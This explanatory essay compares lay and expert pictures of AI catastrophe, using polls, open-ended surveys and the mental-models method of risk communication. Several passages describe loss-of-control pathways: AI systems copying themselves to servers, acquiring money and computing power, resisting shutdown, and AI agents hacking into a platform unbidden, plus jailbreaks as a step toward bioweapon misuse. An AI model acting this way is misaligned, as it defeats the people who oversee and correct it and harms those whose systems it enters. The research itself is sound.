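# How Public Ideas of AI Catastrophe Differ from Expert Threat Models

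## How lay and expert pictures of AI catastrophe can be compared

Many scientists and ordinary citizens think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023, some of the best-known AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Specialists have written many accounts of how it might, and pollsters and social scientists have asked the public for theirs. The public's accounts often differ from the specialists'.

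In a poll from the same year, YouGov showed people a list of threats and let them pick up to three that they thought most likely to cause human extinction. About 17% picked "AI/robots", well behind nuclear war (55%) and climate change (38%), according to Rethink Priorities (2024). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, has chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none on robots. The AI in those chapters is software that writes malicious code, coaches someone in a laboratory, or carries on when its operators want it to stop. A person who picked "AI/robots" may have had one of these threats in mind or a war against androids, and the poll doesn't show which.

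### The basic terms

Lay and expert pictures of AI catastrophe need to be compared pathway by pathway, because "AI risk" is too broad a unit. A pathway is a causal story of how AI leads to catastrophe, covering who or what acts, by what means, through which steps, and to what harm. A threat model is a specialist's explicit account of a pathway, including the capabilities and conditions that each step needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides risk modelling into two jobs, mapping the causal routes from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how severe each route is. Specialists have made much more progress on the mapping. Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and the field has no agreed best practice for quantifying it.

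Many of these pathways fall under misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' or society's wishes in ways people cannot correct. Biological uplift is the added ability that AI gives someone trying to make or use a biological weapon, beyond other available help. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help. In resource acquisition, an AI system obtains money, computing power or access to keep itself running or pursue its own goals.

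Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or social collapse, though specialists set different thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

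The gap between those thresholds causes confusion. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Anyone who takes "catastrophe" to mean "extinction" will badly misread that figure, since a cyberattack could pass the $100 billion mark without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their experts may have pictured different causal routes to the same threshold. A probability given without a causal route shows very little about whether two people agree. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it dwelt on extinction "without specifying by which mechanism".

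### The mental-models method

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something functions and how it could go wrong. In the 1990s Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a method for comparing these ideas with what experts know, so that communicators could write better warnings about hazards. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) starts from the rule that communicators should tell people what they need to know and don't already know. Communicators often break this seemingly obvious rule. They ask technical experts what the public should hear, have a committee review the draft, and blame the audience when the message fails.

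The first step is to build the expert model, using a procedure that Fischhoff and a co-author describe in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers ask members of the intended audience about their goals and options, ask scientists what is relevant to those goals and options, and draw the answers as an influence diagram. Each node is a factor, and an arrow runs from one node to another if knowing the first should change a prediction about the second. For example, knowing a patient's age changes the predicted chance of severe COVID-19.

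The interviews come next, and the order of the questions matters. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, advise interviewers to open as broadly as they can, because a specific question can introduce ideas the interviewee didn't already have. In the early 1990s their interviewers began with "tell us about climate change". People talked about the ozone hole, aerosol cans and carbon dioxide, and rarely about energy use. If the interviewers had started with energy, they would have planted that idea and missed the confusion. Pollsters face the same choice between unprompted answers, which people give in their own words, and prompted answers, which people pick or rate after the pollster names them. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to bring out the most common beliefs, and a larger survey can then measure how common each one is.

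Researchers next compare the two models and correct both. In one study, householders assumed that radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into buildings, contaminates a home permanently, but owners can readily fix the problem. In Kenya, farmers had rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses, and food-safety experts did not know that shoppers feared the chemical and would not buy the meat.

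Writers draft the message only after this. They build on what people already have right, add what is missing and correct misconceptions, using words the audience uses. They then test the message, first by asking readers to think aloud as they read a draft and finally, in Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom's version, by running a randomised trial against a control.

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* reviewed the literature up to February 2014 and found more than 100 papers that applied the approach, but only 12 that tested a resulting message against a control. All 12 reported some benefit, most often in readers' knowledge. Only five used random assignment, and only four tested the message on its intended audience. There is better evidence that the method finds gaps between lay and expert understanding than that it closes them, if only because so few studies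 have tested whether it does.

Researchers have applied the early stages of this method to AI at least once. For the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*, they interviewed 11 specialists and 25 members of the public in 2020, but about predictive algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care rather than catastrophe. For catastrophe, threat models have to stand in for the expert diagram, open-ended survey answers for the interviews, and polls for the larger survey, with separate experiments to test the messages. Different teams gathered this evidence at different times and used different definitions, so some apparent gaps between the public and experts will come from combining these sources.

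### Dread and unfamiliarity

People who agree on every fact about a hazard can still rank its risk differently. From the 1970s onward, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, and found that expected deaths only partly explained lay judgements of risk. Lay people also saw more risk in hazards they dreaded, because these seemed uncontrollable or could kill many people at once, and in unfamiliar hazards, which were new or hard to observe. Experts' ratings matched expected deaths much more closely. In one comparison of 30 hazards, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

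Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* gives a parallel case from environmental policy. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In Roper polls from about the same time, the public ranked chemical waste disposal and water pollution highest, and indoor air pollution much lower. Slovic's work suggests that the public worries less about radon partly because it occurs naturally and kills people one at a time, years after exposure.

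A machine takeover is about as dreadful and unfamiliar as a hazard can be. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) applied rating scales in Slovic's tradition to AI. In it, 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 out of 71 short scenarios. The experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen and saw less risk and more benefit in them. In their overall judgments, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it a third as much. The scenarios range from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat", so the result concerns attitudes to AI in general. Still, better information alone seems unlikely to remove a difference in weights. Someone might accept a specialist's probabilities for both a machine takeover and a cyberattack on hospitals and still rank the takeover higher.

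### Four kinds of mismatch

The public may omit a pathway altogether, as the climate interviewees mostly omitted energy use. People can fear a machine takeover without picturing an AI system that rents servers with stolen money and installs copies of itself on them, which is roughly what resource acquisition and autonomous replication would look like in practice. An omission is the easiest mismatch to correct because people have no contrary belief to give up.

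Experts may also rank a popular scenario low. A communicator then has to argue against the audience's view, and needs evidence that experts considered the scenario and discounted it. A scenario's absence from an expert review is not enough. Bengio and colleagues, for example, have no chapter on robots, but they limited their review to risks that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do.

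Sometimes the public and experts name the same pathway but weight it differently. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked US registered voters and AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. Voters rated existential risks as more likely than experts did. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to expect geopolitical trouble, and those who expected geopolitical trouble tended to expect catastrophe. Experts mostly treated these as separate matters. The two groups therefore disagree about the links between risks (the arrows in an influence diagram) as well as the risks themselves (the nodes).

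Mismatches are easiest to miss when lay people and experts use one label for two different mechanisms, because they appear to agree. Many of the climate interviewees conflated global warming with the hole in the ozone layer. The label "AI/robots" can cause the same problem, and so can experts' own categories. Saeri and colleagues put harm that requires a human to use AI under "weapons & cyberattacks", and harm that could come from misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or accident under "dangerous capabilities". They acknowledge that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

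### One pandemic, two accounts

An AI-assisted pandemic is a good test of the vocabulary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity on the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, and on how particular AI capabilities would change that chance. The table compares a pathway of that kind with a lay version, invented here for illustration, that could go by the same name.

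| Part of the pathway | A specialist's version | A possible lay version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person without expert training who wants to start an outbreak | The AI system itself |
| Means | A language model that helps with laboratory problems, and genetic material from a commercial supplier | A new virus of the AI system's own design |
| Steps | Get past the model's safeguards, obtain the material, produce live virus, release it, infection spreads | The AI system makes the virus and releases it; the middle is blank |
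| Harm | More than 100,000 deaths | Human extinction |

A specialist may fear that someone will misuse AI to start a pandemic, while a layperson fears that an AI beyond human control will start one. A pollster would record both as "AI causes a pandemic". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts extinction scenarios by whose intent to kill drives them: a state's, an institution's, an individual's, the AI system's or nobody's. An engineered pandemic could fit any of the five categories.

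The choice of box affects which precautions make sense. The median specialist in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Each measure acts on one step. Screening might also hinder an AI system that ordered material for itself, but jailbreak protection would not, because no human would be trying to get around the system's refusals. Someone whose mental model lacks the steps between AI and catastrophe would see no reason to regulate companies that sell DNA.

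### Which experts

In work on AI catastrophe, "expert" covers researchers who publish on AI, people who write threat models, and specialists in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or nuclear command. A gap between the public and one of these groups may disappear or reverse when the public is compared with another.

AI researchers may not know the arguments in a threat model. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that capable AI systems with very different final goals would still seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people control and as an agent that they may not be able to control. The least worried respondents were also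 the least familiar with concepts like instrumental convergence. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts first, though people who find the worry far-fetched also have little reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part.

Experts' answers, like the public's, depend on how the question is asked. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and few mentioned existential threats. That is compatible with the 5% median from the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked and still worry more about something else.

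Domain specialists know the obstacles in their own field but may underestimate or overestimate AI. Most of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched one by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had specialists predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted the laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with access to language models to complete the three core tasks. With the models of summer 2025, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Generalist forecasters with strong track records came closer, predicting 16%. AI's ability to answer hard questions about failed experiments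 evidently differs from its ability to help beginners carry them out, so a threat model needs an estimate of both.

The mental-models method assumes that the expert model is more accurate than the public's. That assumption is safe for radon, which scientists can measure in any basement. It is harder to justify for AI catastrophe, which nobody has observed, and Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. The expert model is still a useful reference point because specialists write down its steps, so others can test them, as the laboratory trial did with one. People seldom spell out their own mental models in that much detail, but when they do, they may know something the specialists have left out, as the Kenyan shoppers did.

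## What people describe in their own words

Open-ended surveys have to substitute for mental-models interviews about AI catastrophe, and most of their questions don't quite fit the topic. Some ask what worries people about AI, and the answers include lazy students and deepfakes as well as takeovers. Others ask what might wipe out humanity, and people name causes without explaining them. Together, the surveys give a fair idea of which dangers people think of unprompted, but a much poorer idea of how people think those dangers would unfold.

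### Why Americans call AI risky

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) has the best sample. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, using a panel it recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Of these, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked that group to give their main reason in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. The table gives the four reasons that Pew describes, with each share converted to a share of all adults.

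| Reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who rate them high | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI weakens human skills and connections | 27% | 15% |
| AI makes accurate information harder to recognise | 18% | 10% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for crime or other malicious ends | 11% | 6% |

The right-hand column probably understates each worry, because the other 43% of adults were not asked the question and some may share it. Pew asked for a main reason, but its coders could put one answer in several categories, so adding the bottom two rows would not give the share of Americans who think about misuse or loss of control.

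Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* prints a few of the answers in full. Its example of the worry about control comes from a man in his sixties, who wrote, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He expected the technology to outpace policy and bring upheaval to everyone. He describes legislators losing control, whereas a specialist who worries about loss of control is thinking of an AI system that disobeys people. Both worries would fall in the same 17%, and Pew's figures can't separate them. The worry about slow regulation may well be more common, since it requires no theory of how machines behave, but one printed answer isn't enough to tell.

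The term "malicious use" is equally broad. Pew quotes a man in his forties who feared that criminals would fake people's faces and voices, steal identities and frame the innocent. Specialists who model misuse also worry about people with bad intentions and capable AI systems, but they have a different weapon and a different number of victims in mind.

### What other open questions bring up

Job loss is not among Pew's four reasons, but it was the most common fear in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which had 330 US adults write down their fears and hopes on a website before seeing anyone else's. Fewer jobs came up 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times, misinformation 55, uncontrollable AI 49, conscious AI 19 and conflict 17. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since Pew asked about risks to society and Moreira and colleagues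 asked people what they themselves feared. They write in their abstract that the public fears AI getting out of control, although participants raised job loss almost three times as often.

The website accepted answers of 70 to 350 characters. The maximum, about 60 words, is enough to name a fear but not to explain how it would come about. The coders then had to group very different fears together. The category "irresponsible use" included crime, surveillance, exploitation by companies and governments, AI's energy use, and intellectual property violations.

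Moreira and colleagues compared these answers with interviews that Time magazine had published with 100 influential people in AI. Jobs were the most common theme in the interviews too, followed by privacy, irresponsible use, innovation and global conflict. Extinction wasn't among the top five themes in either group. The comparison is loose, since Time's reporters tailored their questions to each person's achievements.

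Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is by far the largest collection of open-ended answers. In December 2025 the company invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude asked the questions and followed up on the replies, so the study is the closest thing to a mental-models interview at scale. Classifiers built on Claude then sorted the worries, and one person could raise several. The most common worry was unreliable answers, raised by 26.7% of participants, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Malicious use was raised by 13.0%. Existential risk, which here covers uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned AI as well as extinction, was raised by 6.7%, or about 5,400 people.

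Those 5,400 people are unusual even among chatbot users. One, an American software engineer, warned that if someone builds superintelligence without solving alignment, "nobody gets to grow up". "Superintelligence" and "alignment" are specialists' terms, which the engineer may have learned from reading specialists. The sample also leans towards people who like AI enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Both would tend to make catastrophe rank lower among the concerns people raised.

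Another of Anthropic's codes, for worries about human autonomy, shows how broad the idea of "control" can be. It applied to 21.9% of the interviewees and covers both AI that makes decisions without oversight and people who become passive. A student in Japan felt that Claude was deciding where its role should end, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". In that account, people hand over control gradually, and the AI system does nothing its makers would call a malfunction.

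Some AI professionals have expressed concerns similar to the Pew respondent's. In the survey that found many of them unfamiliar with safety concepts, Field also asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent answered that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. Another complained that people trace catastrophe to rogue AI and overlook slow structural harms, such as fake news that destroys a shared view of the world, automation that widens inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontations. These are selected quotations, so they don't show how many professionals agree.

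### Naming a cause of extinction

In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to list three things most likely to make humanity extinct in the next 100 years (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024). After weighting the sample to match the population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters (10%). Climate change was the most common answer (58%), ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids and other cosmic events (25%).

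A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. The AI category included any answer that mentioned robots or AI, while man-made pandemics had their own category. Someone who expects terrorists to engineer a virus with a chatbot's help would naturally name "an engineered virus" as the cause of extinction, and that answer would not be counted under AI. Similarly, someone who expects an AI system to set off a nuclear war would naturally answer "nuclear war". So the 9% mostly consists of people who see AI as the cause of the disaster, and leaves out people who think AI would help someone else cause one, as it does in every misuse pathway.

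Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, although its manifesto had not mentioned it. Elsey and Moss suggest that these voters seldom listed climate change, which left room among their three permitted answers for something less obvious. They also suspect that some people think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly. If so, the open-ended answers understate how many people have AI in mind, and more of them would choose it from a pollster's list, where it looks like a respectable answer.

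The British figure is old as well. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has tracked awareness of extinction risk from AI since 2022, asks nearly the same question of about 300 Americans at a time. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". Its latest results are in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk). The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026.

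With samples of that size, each figure could be off by about five points, and the group does not find the 34% very meaningful on its own. But the ten-point rise since December 2025 is larger than chance would easily produce. The Observatory tentatively attributes it to faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" with heavy media coverage. Pew, Anthropic, and Elsey and Moss did their fieldwork before that summer, so their figures for AI as a catastrophic threat are probably too low for the end of 2026. The Observatory counts only the word "AI", so its data don't show whether the people who now write it also have a clearer picture of what AI would do.

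### Why some people reject the idea

People who reject the risk say more about mechanisms than people who accept it. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers also asked people to explain their answers, and coded the explanations of the 31% who disagreed. They did not formally code the rest, partly because many of those who agreed only repeated that AI was a risk.

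The most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Younger objectors raised it more often (43%) than older ones (28%). The statement's wording invited this reply because it named two other dangers, and someone who objects to the comparison may still want action on AI. Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, though some of them had other fears, such as governments using AI against their own people. About 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. One of them couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down a text message reliably, which was a fair reason for doubt in 2023 but is a weaker one now.

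The remaining objections are rarer but more useful, because they show which step toward catastrophe a person doubts. Nearly 9% of the objectors thought that AI would stay under human control, many of them reasoning that people program it. One did not see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". A further 5% thought AI could not cause such harm, usually because it lacks feelings, consciousness or enough intelligence. Only two people mentioned AI's lack of a body, and one of them wondered how AI "could possibly achieve it without a physical body".

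These objections are sensible responses to accounts that leave out the steps leading to catastrophe, and specialists answer them by describing those steps. An AI system that breaks into computer networks, or pays people to act for it, doesn't need a body. A system that has copied itself to computers in several countries has no single off switch. Readers who knew about these steps might still doubt that an AI system could carry them out. Rethink Priorities suggests testing whether people change their minds once they have heard the replies.

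The objections also matter less than their vividness suggests. The 9% who trusted in human control made up less than 3% of the whole sample. In 2023, the belief that the problem could wait was a larger obstacle to persuading people who disagreed with the statement.

### How often the expert pathways come up

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy of extinction scenarios mainly to answer the question "but how?", which they call ever-present in debates about AI policy. Pollsters have rarely asked the public that question. So few studies ask people open-ended questions about how AI would cause a catastrophe, and then press them on the steps, that researchers have to estimate how often people describe any one pathway from surveys designed for other purposes.

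These surveys give only a rough upper limit on how many people raise cyber intrusion or biological weapons. Anthropic grouped hacking, cyberattacks, scams, fraud, weapons, military systems and bioweapons together as malicious use, which 13% of its interviewees raised. The share who raised cyber intrusion or biological weapons must be smaller, and is probably much smaller, because scams and fraud are the crimes that chatbot users are most likely to have encountered. The interviewee Anthropic quotes on malicious use worried about autonomous weapons, which would remove the person who now has to "sit and decide to harm someone else". Pew's 11% covers a similar mixture and comes only from people who had already rated the risks as high.

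Self-copying and resource acquisition are even harder to find in the published results. Neither is among the categories that Anthropic or Elsey and Moss describe, and none of the comments that Pew and Rethink Priorities printed mentions an AI system copying itself or gathering money and computing power. A few people may still have written about such things. Moreira and colleagues, for instance, kept only themes that at least ten participants had raised, so an answer about an AI system spreading from server to server would probably have been grouped under "uncontrollable AI".

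People seem to rarely volunteer these two pathways, but we can only guess how rarely, because nobody designed the surveys to look for them. A better study would start with an open-ended question, keep asking "and then what would happen?" until respondents had nothing to add, and have coders record the actor, means and steps separately. Anthropic's interviews show that an automated interviewer can ask follow-up questions of tens of thousands of people, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

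### Where the images come from

Robots aren't the first thing people mention when they describe AI. In the FrameWorks Institute's two-hour interviews with members of the public, "smart" products such as Alexa and Fitbit came up more readily than robots taking over. Moreira and colleagues found something similar when they asked 330 participants to describe AI to a friend. The largest group, 132 people, described a system that finds patterns and makes predictions, and 81 described a human-like companion.

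The FrameWorks Institute traced the takeover story to two ordinary assumptions. Its interviewees thought of AI as a replacement for human beings; they saw a smart speaker, for example, as an artificial personal assistant. They also assumed that AI would keep improving. Science fiction supplies the imagery, but anyone who holds both beliefs can conclude without it that machines will surpass and displace people.

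The same interviewees rarely described the machine itself as dangerous when they talked about harm. They saw technology as objective and its makers as well-meaning, so they blamed harm on "glitches" or on "bad actors" who misused a good tool. The bad actor fits the specialist's idea of misuse fairly well. A glitch is a much poorer match for loss of control, because it is an exception that someone can repair, whereas specialists worry about an AI system that pursues the wrong goal very effectively and interferes with the repair. Interviewees also spoke of data that people "fed" into AI and answers that it "spits out", but said nothing about what happens in between. The Rethink Priorities objectors ran into the same gap. The interviewees were talking about predictive algorithms, two years before ChatGPT came out, so it would be rash to treat their views as the public's current theory of catastrophe.

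Cave and Dihal, in a study that Moreira and colleagues summarise, analysed more than 300 news articles, literary works and films and identified eight basic hopes and fears about AI in Western societies. This inventory shows which images are in circulation, but not who picked up a fear from a film and who already had it. Because it combines news with fiction, it also reveals little about the effect of news coverage alone. About 3% of the Rethink Priorities objectors wrote that worried people had seen too many science-fiction films.

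Fiction may have a subtler effect on the objections. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), cultural narratives give people ready-made ideas of AI, including a bodiless, autonomous and sentient being, and these narratives conflate autonomy with sentience. Someone who links the two will naturally look for feelings before worrying about a takeover. One objector to the 2023 statement reasoned this way, and thought AI unlikely to have a motive "because they don't experience actual emotion". Instrumental convergence, as specialists describe it, requires a goal but no emotion. The people who told Moreira and colleagues that they feared conscious AI also seem to have linked autonomy with sentience, but drew the opposite conclusion.

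More recently, the press has begun to explain the expert pathways directly. In September 2026, after AI researchers had publicly put a non-zero chance on AI killing off humanity within a decade, the news site Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The article described two broad routes, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. It also named biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure, self-replication, resistance to shutdown, and AI that helps to build stronger versions of itself. A reader of the article would know more of the specialists' terms than almost any survey respondent quoted above.

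The article explained the steps less well. In one sentence a rogue AI develops biological weapons "for nefarious actors", which mixes misuse with loss of control and leaves it unclear who wants the deaths. A reader would learn that AI might replicate itself but not how it could keep running, because the article never describes an AI system earning money or renting computers. An article of that length can hardly do more. If articles like it spread, people may soon use more expert vocabulary in open answers, and researchers would need to ask about the steps to find out whether people's understanding had changed too.

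Chatbots are a newer, odd source. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also asked them to choose the likeliest cause from four options, shuffled each time. The models chose loss of control, labelled "rogue AI", in 88% of answers, competitive pressure between companies or countries in 10%, and organisational failures in 1%. Malicious use rounded to zero, although Kauk's description of that option mentioned terrorists using AI to create deadly pathogens.

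Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments. The models probably repeat what people have written about AI, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. His question also favours loss of control, because malicious use is more likely to kill a million people than to permanently disempower humanity, and each model could choose only one cause. An ordinary user asking the same thing in conversation would get a longer reply that might well cover weapons. Even so, the models' answers conflict with the public's unprompted ones, at least among Claude's users, who raised malicious use about twice as often as existential risk. People who ask a chatbot how AI could end humanity will probably hear about loss of control first and have to ask separately about misuse.

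## What people choose from a pollster's list

Far more people say they worry about a danger when a pollster names it. In June 2025, about one in ten American adults told Pew, in their own words, that they rated the risks of AI high because people may be unable to control it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". The different questions probably account for most of the gap, though fifteen months of news also separate the two surveys.

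### One fear, six percentages

Quinnipiac's wording makes it easy to express concern. Because the question says "could potentially", people need only think the outcome is possible, and their concern can reflect how bad it would be as much as how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably be "somewhat concerned". In the poll, 35% of Americans were "somewhat concerned" and another 38% were "very concerned".

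Politico asked about the size of the risk in a poll of 2,064 US adults, which Public First conducted online on September 13–15, 2026. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The scale has no numbers, so a "moderate" risk of extinction might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. It also has no deadline, so some of the 17% may have been thinking of a distant century.

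Other pollsters get much smaller figures. The Argument, an American magazine, found in June 2026 that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% named AI as a top issue. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported a survey of 1,128 US citizens on August 14–16, 2025, in which 16% included AI when choosing up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" from a list.

| What people said | Pollster and date | Share |
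|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| That risk is significant or almost certain | Politico, September 2026 | 37% |
| Extinction from AI is likely | The Argument, June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of the likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
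| AI is a top issue | The Argument, June 2026 | 6% |

One person could be counted in the first two rows but not the other four without contradicting themselves. They would be somewhat concerned about AI and call the risk moderate, but think extinction unlikely, pick nuclear war and a pandemic from YouGov's list, and care most about the cost of living. Campaigners who cite the top row and sceptics who cite the bottom one may therefore be describing the same people.

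### People using AI, or AI acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse by humans led 52% to 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that they expected neither. The order was the same in Anthropic's interviews with Claude users.

The 33% includes only Americans who fear autonomous AI more than misuse, because people who fear both had to choose. A majority worries about something close to loss of control when a pollster asks about it separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

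Support for keeping AI under control is higher still. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same of protecting workers. The man who told Pew that lawmakers would be too slow to control AI and a specialist who expects an AI system to resist being shut down would presumably both agree about the importance of human control.

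Quinnipiac's two options are more specific about who causes the harm, but not about how. "Humans using AI to do harm to humanity" could describe a terrorist with a virus or a government that spies on its citizens. An autonomous agent doing harm could be a system that has escaped its developers or an army drone that picks the wrong target on its own. Specialists can learn from the answers which actor people fear more, but not how people expect the harm to happen.

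### Which expert pathways pollsters name

Of the pathways that specialists model, cyber intrusion has the clearest polling. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults on October 9–13, 2026, and 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems, compared with 65% for significant job losses, according to WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). People rarely bring up hacking when they aren't asked about it. In the open answers that Moreira and colleagues collected, job loss was the most common fear, and hacking was not a category.

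The phrase covers both criminals using AI tools and AI agents that nobody told to hack, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It also covers any amount of damage, from a stolen password to a failed power grid. The 73% therefore accept that AI makes hacking more dangerous, which is the first step of the specialists' pathway. It is unknown whether they would also accept the later steps, which lead to catastrophe.

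General surveys of AI tend to leave out the pathways to catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on two waves of a national panel, of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Annenberg asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years on 13 areas of life, which did not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

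Respondents were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected AI to have a negative impact, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only item on which a majority (57%) expected a positive impact. Pessimism about privacy was about the same among the heaviest AI users (69%) and people who had not used AI in the past month (68%). However, 29% of the heaviest users expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. "Data security" is the closest term on Annenberg's list to cyber intrusion, and most people probably took it to mean the security of their own data.

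Annenberg's list can't show whether Americans fear for their privacy more than for their lives, because it did not offer fear for their lives as an option. It also omits biological uplift, and YouGov's list includes "a pandemic" without mentioning who or what might start one. Neither list includes self-copying or resource acquisition. Answers to open questions suggest that people seldom think of these pathways, but a closed question is needed to find out whether they would accept them.

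### How the other options change the answer

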